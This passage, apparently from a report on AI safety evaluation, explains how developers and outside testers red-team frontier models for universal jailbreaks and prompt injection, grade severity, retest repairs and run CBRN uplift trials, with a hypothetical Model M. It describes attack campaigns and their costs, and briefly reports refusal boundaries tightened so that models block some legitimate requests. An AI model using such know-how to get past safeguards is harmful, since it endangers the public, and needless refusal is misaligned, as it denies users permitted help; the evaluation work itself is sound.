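On xAI's Grok 4.5, the expert-guided attacks yielded 385 universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 from twice as many random attacks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same two-to-one ratio of attacks, the figures were 231 and 18. Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining automation with expert judgement evidently works better than automation alone, at least on models that these techniques can break.

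People's advantage over automated attacks looked larger in earlier campaigns. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that people succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests against defences that automated attacks had broken less than 10% of the time. But the people could hold a conversation while the programs sent a single message, so the comparison doesn't separate human skill from the benefit of being able to try again. Some of OpenAI's current automated attackers also respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several messages.

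The developer's own staff can start early, know where the system is weak and can see its internal workings. They also share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it, and their employer wants to launch. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outsiders are more likely to try something the developer didn't expect, but they often have only days to work before a launch. A standing arrangement can give them more time. OpenAI reports that the UK institute began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 as continuing work not tied to any one release.

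M's team chooses six vetted specialists and an automated attacker for the biology testing, and a public competition for prompt injection. Two of the specialists come from outside the company.

### Instructions, time and attempts

Testers need to know what they are looking for, when to stop and which systems they may touch, since some tests in 2026 reached the systems of real companies. They also have to save each message and response, the model's version and settings, and any failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a misleading success rate afterwards without such detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not good enough.

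How testers are paid affects which attacks they submit. A prize for every break encourages them to submit many variations of one that works, so paying for the first break of each kind is a better way to get them to look for others. Gray Swan used both a leaderboard and first-break prizes in the challenge where competitors could see the models' reasoning. It also required each submission to work in all of several test cases, because a model's answers vary enough that an attack may succeed once by luck. About 7% of submissions passed.

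The team can set its budget in hours, attempts or money. FAR.AI reports spending about $58 to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 on the two models where the search failed. Cost is a helpful measure because the team can compare it with the attacker's resources stated in the threat model. A hobbyist might give up well before spending $14,200, but a criminal group might not. The figure also depends on FAR.AI's stock of published techniques, and somebody with a new idea could pay much less. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard.

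M's specialists get two weeks and 300 attempts on the finished product. If one of them succeeds, the others carry on, because the product may have other flaws that the team needs to repair.

### Severity

A break can be anything from a rude joke to a working method of attack, so the team has to grade what it finds. When it made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up scores for four properties:

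- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, graders stop and rate the finding informational, however clever the technique. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Graders can raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, for instance because no fix is expected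 soon, but they can't lower it.

The scale provides the baseline that Vaccaro and colleagues found missing from most red-team reports. But the capability gain is still an estimate, like Scale AI's score for "capability uplift". An experiment that compares expert teams with a control group would measure the gain.

Developers and outside testers can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its first launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A published severity scale gives the two sides something specific to argue about and makes developers' statements easier to interpret. For example, Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 could be true even if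 there were several less severe ones.

### Repair and retest

The quickest repair is to block the attack the tester reported, but a slightly different version may still work. More lasting repairs change the model's training or the filters around it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from automated red-teaming to improve the filters' coverage, and then for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

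A retest needs to include old attacks because a later round of training can undo a repair. But these attacks are easier to resist if the developer has trained the model on them. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an attacker program that had supplied none of the training data. A model that resists both the familiar attacker and the new one has probably learned something more general than how to recognise the familiar one.

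OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to break earlier models, and it notes that those models were bound to do worse on them. The gap between an older and a newer model on such a test is weak evidence of how the two would compare against attacks designed for the newer one.

Jailbreak resistance can also get worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card for its November 2026 models, quotes the company as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their jailbreak resistance declined. Moving the boundary is a quick fix, but it makes the models refuse some legitimate requests. Anthropic accepts the same tradeoff with Fable 5.1, whose filters block some harmless cyber requests to leave a wider margin for error.

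### What no break in 300 attempts means

Suppose M's specialists make their 300 attempts and none succeeds. Like a benchmark score of zero, this result has a margin of error. If the true chance of success per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

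The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the chance per attempt is below about 1%. That sounds reassuring until somebody tries 100 times. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

An attacker who spent an afternoon trying would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes.

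Real attempts are rarely independent. If the specialists had ten basic ideas and tried 30 wordings of each, a safeguard that stops one wording may well stop the other 29. In the extreme case, the team has effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper bound on the chance that a new idea works is about 26%. The number of different ideas matters more than the number of messages, so a report that gives only the number of messages can make an exercise look more thorough than it was.

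Attackers also learn from their attempts. Suppose the first 50 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and what the attacker learns from them raises the chance to 3% for each of the next 50. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 87%, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed at 1%. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or publish it, and the original 1% no longer applies. But some attackers repeat the same failed idea 100 times, and their chance of success is lower than 63%.

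For this reason, OpenAI's test of Astra against adaptive attackers reports results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker gets n attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate can only fall as n grows, and how steeply it falls is more informative than an average over all attempts.

### Why two published rates often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must be a sound measurement of its quantity. Published comparisons often fail to meet one or the other.

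The simplest mistake in comparing jailbreak methods is to give them different numbers of attempts. A study of an older Llama model reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established method on 31%. But it judged the established method on one response per request and its own on the most harmful of 392. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a similar model harmful questions 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and at least one answer was graded as harmful for 83% of the questions. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The graders were not identical, but much of that method's success may have come from repetition.

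The choice of target requests matters as much, since a model can look safer than another simply because its testers asked for worse things. The same earlier comparison included ten requests for forbidden political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answers most of these isn't necessarily unsafe. FAR.AI published *ClearHarm*, a set of test questions, to address the same problem. Many existing sets include requests for medical advice or for arguments supporting extreme political opinions, which a developer may reasonably want its model to provide.

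Graders add their own errors, and these can differ from one model to another. The expected rate is:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If two models each give harmful answers to half of all attacks, they are equally safe, but a grader's errors can make one look worse. Suppose the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the measured rates differ by 14 points. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to publish a grader's error rates separately for each model and each method of attack.

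The term "universal jailbreak" has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in an area, while the UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all of them.

Gray Swan's tracker avoids some of these problems by running the same private tests on many models. In early December 2026 it had results for 54 models on misuse of chemistry and biology, given as the chance of a break within one attempt. For prompt injection, iAfrica reports the tracker's figures for the chance of a break within 15 attacks. They ran from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Several recent figures look alike and measure different things:

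| Model and rate | What the attacker wanted | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9% (Gray Swan) | Help with biological weapons | One attempt |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% (iAfrica) | An agent that obeys hidden instructions | Up to 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% (OpenAI) | An agent that obeys hidden instructions, using attacks selected from earlier competitions | Up to 15 attempts |
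| GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% (Gray Swan) | A break in the November competition | Each message sent |

Converting a one-attempt success rate into a 15-attempt rate requires knowing how the success rate varies across scenarios. Suppose attacks on 100 scenarios succeed 10% of the time on average. If every scenario has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, 15 independent attempts per scenario will break about 79 of them. If ten scenarios always break and the other 90 never do, 15 attempts will still break only ten. The competition's rate also counts each message as an attempt, so a break that took ten messages appears as one success in ten attempts.

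The tracker is most useful for comparing models on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% on biology and the 6.2% of Google's Gemini 4 Neon come from the same benchmark, though grading errors could still account for part of a gap that size. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, which Gray Swan keeps private to stop them from leaking into training data. They also have to trust Gray Swan's independence. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. His board seat is a reason to want other groups to run similar tests, though it is not evidence of bias.

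### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether red-teaming for generative AI was security theatre, a measure that makes people feel protected without protecting them much. They complained that organisations use the word for exercises with very different purposes, testers, access and consequences, so a company that says "we red-teamed the model" commits itself to almost nothing. They saw some value in the practice but objected to treating it as an answer to every risk.

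A later study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the criticism. It draws on interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate collections of attack prompts. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the job as exploring a model or as sorting its answers into categories. Their ideas of risk also led them to neglect who the user is, where the model is in use and how a conversation develops. Most such collections are in English and come from institutions in richer countries. A model could pass a test built from them and still fail with a teenager writing in Swahili, because the test didn't cover that case. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common these gaps are, but they suggest that a good result often reflects what the testers thought to ask.

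The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is hard to apply to SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, after which OpenAI replaced the variant SecureBio had tested, or to the UK institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It fits much better when a company mentions red-teaming in a launch announcement without describing the testers, their attempts, the severity of what they found or any repairs. Readers then can't tell whether the safeguards were strong or the testers didn't look hard enough.

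Defenders of red-teaming can also reply that much of it isn't meant to produce a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues have doubts about success rates, but they exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to show that a failure is possible and to find problems nobody had thought of. Showing that a failure is possible doesn't require a representative sample of attacks or comparable success rates. The failure must be real, though, so another tester should be able to reproduce it, and a specialist should check that the answer is correct, because graders sometimes mistake a model's nonsense for harmful help.

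If one of the 300 attempts against M had succeeded, the attack success rate would have been 0.3%, lower than most of the rates in Gray Swan's tracker. But if the technique used in that attempt could get M to answer all 30 biology requests, any attacker who learned it could use it every time, and the team would have to repair M before releasing it.

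## Designing an uplift trial

A jailbreak that gets M to answer all 30 biology requests would matter much less if a search engine could supply the same answers. M's team runs an uplift trial to find out how much difference M makes. The trial's figures are again invented.

### Three conditions

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the same tasks to people with only ordinary tools such as web search, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. The uplift ratio, U, is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it.

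The model-alone condition shows what the person contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues use it in a synergy ratio, which compares the combination with whichever does better alone:

S = person with model ÷ the higher of (person alone, model alone)

Suppose people succeed at a written task 10% of the time alone and 20% of the time with the model, while the model alone succeeds 30% of the time. U is 2.0 (20%/10%), but S is only 0.67 (20%/30%). The model doubled people's success rate, but they would have done better by copying its answers. A more practised user might reach 30%, so the release team should treat the U of 2.0 as a low estimate. If people with the model had succeeded 45% of the time, S would be 1.5, and they would have outperformed both people alone and the model alone.

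A chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so the model-alone condition is mainly useful for written and computer tasks.

### Why the ratio needs the difference beside it

Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio U because it has no units and almost anyone can understand "five times as likely". But the ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. If a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, U is 5 and four more people in every thousand succeed. If it raises the rate from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, but 400 more in every thousand succeed. A baseline of 40% also limits U to 2.5, however good the model is. Readers therefore need both success rates and the difference between them in percentage points.

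The ratio is even less reliable for grades. If two plans get 2 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, the ratio of their grades is 2. On a scale of 1 to 11, the same plans would get 3 and 5, and the ratio would be about 1.7, although the difference would still be two points.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny, because the model may have enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. But chance alone can easily raise the flag. If none of 60 people succeed without the model, U is infinite whether one or 30 out of 60 succeed with it. The true baseline may also be above zero, since no successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%. The team should look at the counts before it concludes that the model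 gave people a new capability.

### Who stands in for the attacker

The participants should resemble the person in the threat model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The trial set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. Participants in the chemical part, for example, needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. People with less knowledge probably couldn't act on a model's guidance, and people with more might not need it.

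Gupta and colleagues also worry that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This seems wrong for a randomized trial, because experts would be in both groups, raising the baseline and more likely shrinking the ratio. The better reason to leave them out is that most developers' policies focus on whether a model enables people who otherwise couldn't pose a serious threat. A trial limited to novices can't show how much the model would help a trained scientist, so a developer worried about skilled attackers needs a separate trial.

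Volunteers also lack an attacker's motivation. Amazon gave its participants a fictional attacker's life history and budget and asked them to plan from that person's point of view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial that paid 153 novices an hourly wage and a completion bonus. Pay helps keep people working, but it may attract participants who approach the task differently from someone with a cause.

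### What each group may use

The control group should have everything the attacker would have without the model. Blocking chatbots no longer keeps AI out, because search engines now show AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries too, on both the network and the devices. Control participants could read online forums but not post, and they couldn't use messaging apps to ask for help. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion, but heavier use would have made the control group more successful and the models look safer than they were.

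With an internet-only control group, the team can measure what AI adds. To measure what M adds beyond publicly available models, the team would need another group that uses one of those models.

Apart from AI access, the groups should be as similar as possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control group, and using one fixed version of the model. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. A real attacker would do the same, but the result then can't be attributed to any particular model.

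Excluding participants who barely use the model or drop out could bias the results, because the people who persist may be unusually able or motivated. The framework therefore recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. Hong and colleagues did this, counting the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. They also ran a separate analysis of those who attended regularly.

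People who don't know how to question a model will get less out of it than a patient attacker. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI models before assigning them to groups, so that the groups wouldn't differ in training. They suspect that more training might have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying training, tools and computing time to find the conditions under which a model becomes dangerous.

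The team must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial without them measures what an attacker could do after getting past them, while a trial with them measures how much the product helps someone who can't get past them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends testing both ways where possible. But turning refusals off can distort the result. Some models have scored higher with safeguards than without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. M's team therefore compares its helpful-only version with the normal one on harmless questions before using it in the trial.

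### Choosing a proxy task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They argue that a proxy task should be, in order of importance:

- **Safe:** no likely mistake creates a hazard.
- **Resolving:** few or no people in the control group can complete it.
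- **Representative:** it resembles work that the attacker in the threat model would have to do, with similar equipment.
- **Segmented:** people who fail one part can still attempt the next.
- **Objective:** success depends on a measurement and not on an observer's impression.

The task must be hard for the control group, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But if hardly anyone succeeds even with the model, the trial can't distinguish a useful model from a useless one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, even though specialists had advised on the design and the researchers had run pilots. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

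Dividing the task into steps reduces this risk because partial progress also counts. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task and later compared how many steps people had completed. However, completing early steps is weaker evidence of danger than completing the whole task, because the last step may be the hardest.

Helping participants who get stuck gives researchers more to observe, but it spoils the comparison between groups. Experts offered such help in the Los Alamos pilot, and the control group did better than the researchers had wanted. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the control group's success rate as the baseline for people working alone.

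An uplift trial that asks participants for written plans can cover an entire attack, from getting materials to avoiding the police, but it doesn't test whether they could carry the plans out. Amazon ran a trial of this kind and had experts estimate whether the plans would work. A laboratory trial measures what people can do, but it covers less of the attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to acquire materials, so they did not face some of the obstacles that would stop a real novice.

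Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure how well performance on one task predicts performance on another. They would score each task on features such as complexity, required knowledge and time, and calculate how similar two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict performance on similar tasks before researchers used it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. They suggest it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results (an R² above 0.25). Their appendix sets a much looser standard, a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation.

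The proposal would make researchers' assumptions easier to check, but full validation still requires measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can't do when that task is dangerous. They can test the method only on pairs of safe tasks and must then assume that it also works for dangerous ones.

### Grading and stopping

Graders who know which participants had the model may unintentionally mark them higher or lower, so Hong and colleagues mixed the two groups' laboratory samples before assessment. Only two coordinators, who did no grading, knew where each sample came from. Written work is harder to disguise. Amazon's staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before the experts read them, but an experienced reader might still recognise a chatbot's style.

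The time limit can change the result as much as the model does. In the earlier bicycle repair example, 10 of 40 people succeeded without the model and 15 of 40 with it, so U was 1.5. Suppose those were the results after one hour, and that after a full day 30 succeeded without the model and 32 with it. U would fall to about 1.07, because the model mainly saved time. Amazon gave participants six hours to write a plan and told its graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months. A short limit is reasonable if the threat model involves someone in a hurry, but otherwise it can exaggerate the model's value.

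A trial also needs a rule for when to stop collecting data. If M's team checked the results after every ten participants and stopped as soon as they looked significant, it would find uplift where there was none far more often than the usual 5% of the time. Before the first participant starts, the team should therefore write down the sample size, the main outcome and the level of uplift that would change its decision. Sometimes the plan has to change. Hong and colleagues lowered one success threshold after the study because of limits in the materials they had supplied, but did so before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

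### Amazon's Threshold Exceedance Criteria

Amazon's design covers most of these choices and adds a formal decision rule. Gupta and colleagues call the whole set of requirements the Threshold Exceedance Criteria. They divide participants into three groups:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Write a plan without the model | Revise it with the model |
| Control-only | Write a plan without the model | Do not take part |
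| Treatment-only | Write a plan with the model | Do not take part |

Amazon measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is help in creating a plan from scratch. To measure it, Amazon compares the treatment-only group's plans with all the Day 1 plans written without the model. In the biological part, this comparison had 49 participants with the model and 90 without. Revisionist uplift is help in improving an existing plan, and Amazon measures it by comparing each crossover participant's two versions. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in ability, so this test can detect smaller effects with the same number of people.

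The revisionist comparison is seriously flawed because no group revises its plan on Day 2 without the model. The crossover participants get the model, but they also get four more hours and a second look at their work. Many people would improve a plan under those conditions without any help. Amazon could have fixed this by bringing the control-only group back to revise with a search engine.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations grade each plan without knowing which group it came from. They rate accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimate the chance of success as a percentage, mostly scoring each stage of the plan separately. Another expert joins if two graders differ by at least three points on a scale or 30 percentage points on a probability.

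Amazon counts uplift as material if at least one of these measures shows an improvement that is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. That means one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a probability. Both generative and revisionist uplift must meet these two requirements.

The 10% requirement prevents a large trial from raising an alarm over a trivial gain, but it works poorly when success is rare. If experts put the chance of success at 2% without the model and 8% with it, the chance has quadrupled, but the six-point gain is too small to count. A rise from 60% to 70% does count, although the uplift ratio, U, is less than 1.2. The 10% rule and the uplift ratio can therefore rank two models differently by how dangerous they are.

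Requiring both kinds of uplift makes a false alarm less likely. It also makes the missing control group less of a problem, since extra time on Day 2 can't produce generative uplift. But an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that helped novices write good plans from the start, but added little to plans they had already written, could fall outside Amazon's definition. Requiring both kinds also makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and the two are roughly independent, the chance that both detect it is only about 64%.

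Amazon's overall finding of uplift also depends on criteria for the quality of the model's instructions and the reliability of the plans. The reliability criterion compares the experts' estimates with the record of past attacks. For radiological weapons, the only area in which Amazon reported material uplift, the threshold for delivery was 7%, because 3 of 42 known plots had reached that stage. This threshold is imprecise because it is based on so few cases, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.5% to 19.5%.

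### What Model M's trial can show

M's team recruits 120 novices, switches off M's safeguards and sets them a harmless laboratory task. Of the 60 people with only the internet, 6 succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 who also have M.

U = 20% ÷ 10% = 2.0

The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 23 points. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 5.0. Because these intervals include a difference of zero and a ratio of 1, the result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

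The best estimate is that M doubled people's success rate, and the data are also compatible with a fivefold increase, so reporting this result as "no uplift" would be a mistake. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If M truly raised success from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in three. Detecting that increase would take about 200 people per group for 80% power and about 325 for 95% power.

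Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a U of 5 or more as an example. The sample size this requires depends heavily on the baseline success rate. A trial would need about 30 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but about 470 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. A threshold of 5 seems high for severe harms. A trial designed around it could easily miss a doubling, which might matter a great deal if many people were attempting the harm.

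An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter. M's team first chooses a margin, say 5 percentage points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is below +5 points and whether it is above −5. If both tests pass, the team can say that any effect is probably too small to matter. In practice, the team checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. M's interval runs from about −1 to 21 points, so M fails the equivalence test.

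M would have failed even if six people had succeeded in each group, because the 90% interval would have run from −9 to +9 points. M could still have nearly doubled the success rate. If M had no effect, the team would need about 620 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference was within 5 points. Good evidence of safety can therefore require many more participants than good evidence of a large danger.

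Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies shouldn't rely on statistical power at all, because people differ too much in ability and motivation. They argue that researchers learn more by recording where participants make mistakes and how they use the model. In early sessions at Los Alamos, for example, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT often got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate alone wouldn't have revealed why they were confused. Such observations help researchers design safeguards and better trials. But they are a poor substitute for numbers when a developer must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a sample of ten people can't show how often an effect occurs.

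### The dispute over multiple tests

Amazon's experts grade many aspects of each plan, and every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If M had no effect and the team ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Amazon uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result would have to be significant at the 0.25% level, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 5% or less. The stricter level also reduces power, so a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level would have only about a 41% chance. The correction is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness probably do.

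Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks. They consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want researchers to report results with and without a correction, along with the size of each effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5%, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. At that level, M's team would need about 335 people per group for 80% power, compared with 200 at the usual level.

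The stricter standard makes sense for a scientific paper claiming that AI helps people do something. In a release decision, a false alarm may delay the developer by a few weeks and lead to some unnecessary safeguards, while a missed danger could kill people, so Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument there. But a team that treated every uncorrected result as a danger would find one in almost any model if it measured enough things. M's team can avoid much of this problem by naming one main outcome in advance, such as completing the whole task, and testing it without a correction. It can then treat an unexpected result on any other measure as a reason to run a second trial.

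## What uplift trials have found

The hypothetical trial of Model M was consistent with an uplift ratio (U) anywhere from 0.8 to 5.0, and most published trials of harmful uplift are at least as uncertain. The published trials differ mainly in what participants had to produce: a written plan, answers on a computer or a physical result in a laboratory. Models have helped people a great deal with computer tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

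### Written plans

In the first trials, people planned a biological attack on paper. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use the internet either alone or with a language model from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI's 2024 study compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, using 50 experts and 50 students. Gupta and colleagues, who survey earlier trials in their account of Amazon's, summarise OpenAI's result as at most mild uplift that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They also list a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, in which Anthropic found no significant uplift.

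This is weak evidence about current models. Even for the models of the time, 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Anthropic's 2025 trials gave higher figures. Participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 1.70 times as well. Each condition had only eight to ten people, and the survey by Gupta and colleagues gives no interval for either ratio. In a group of eight, one participant who scores 40 points higher than expected raises the average by five points, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation than its earlier models.

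Amazon ran a far larger trial. It invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 of them produced usable plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, some with the help of an unreleased frontier model and some without. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report material uplift, by the rule described in the last section, only for radiological weapons. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. In the chemical part, experts rated 69% of the model's sampled conversations as at least as good as expert instruction, but the plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. The control group may have found much of the same information with a search engine, or participants may not have made good use of the model's answers.

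The radiological finding is hard to interpret. Amazon's rule counts uplift as material only if the same measure shows both generative uplift (for new plans) and revisionist uplift (for existing ones). For radiological weapons, the paper's text describes significant generative uplift on technical measures, but neither the text nor the recommendations for that field mention revisionist uplift. Technical experts gave plans written from scratch with the model a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but gave revised plans only 17%, although the people revising had worked for longer. The verdict depends on a colour-coded chart, where a cell is red only if a measure passed both tests. If no radiological measure has a red cell, the paper found only generative uplift, which isn't enough to count as material.

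Experts also differed widely in how they graded the same plans. Technical experts put the average chance of delivering a biological weapon at 7%, while specialists in attackers' operations put it at 25%, and nobody can carry out the plans to find out which group was right. Amazon used the lower estimate, which was far below its 26% reliability threshold for biology. The higher estimate would have been just below it.

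### Biology tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some multiple-choice questions and others long coding tasks. The control group could search the internet but not use AI. The other participants could also use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

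The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is probably an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in each group, misreported as a ratio of accuracies. The results section labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is 3.4 to 3.6 times as high. From a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to accuracy about 3.6 times as high, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which is still a large effect.

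Only ten of the 57 participants answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, which make up six of the eight sets. These ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one coding task. The results on virology questions therefore come from ten people, most of them in-person staff paid by the hour. Some participants had previously worked on testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices have not.

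On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists. Zhang and colleagues report that assisted novices beat experts on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline. But the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results are not evidence that a novice with a model knows more than an expert with one.

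Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Assisted novices beat every model on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, but the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found its questions online.

The safeguards didn't seem to hinder most participants with models. In their written responses, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it, and many of the questions would look like ordinary biology to a model.

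### Laboratory work

Two early laboratory trials were tiny. Anthropic tested eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. In a pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten laboratory employees to do a standard task, getting harmless bacteria to take up new DNA. Five had internet access, and the other five had both internet access and OpenAI's o1. More people succeeded with the model, but the groups were so small that one person doing worse could have reversed the result.

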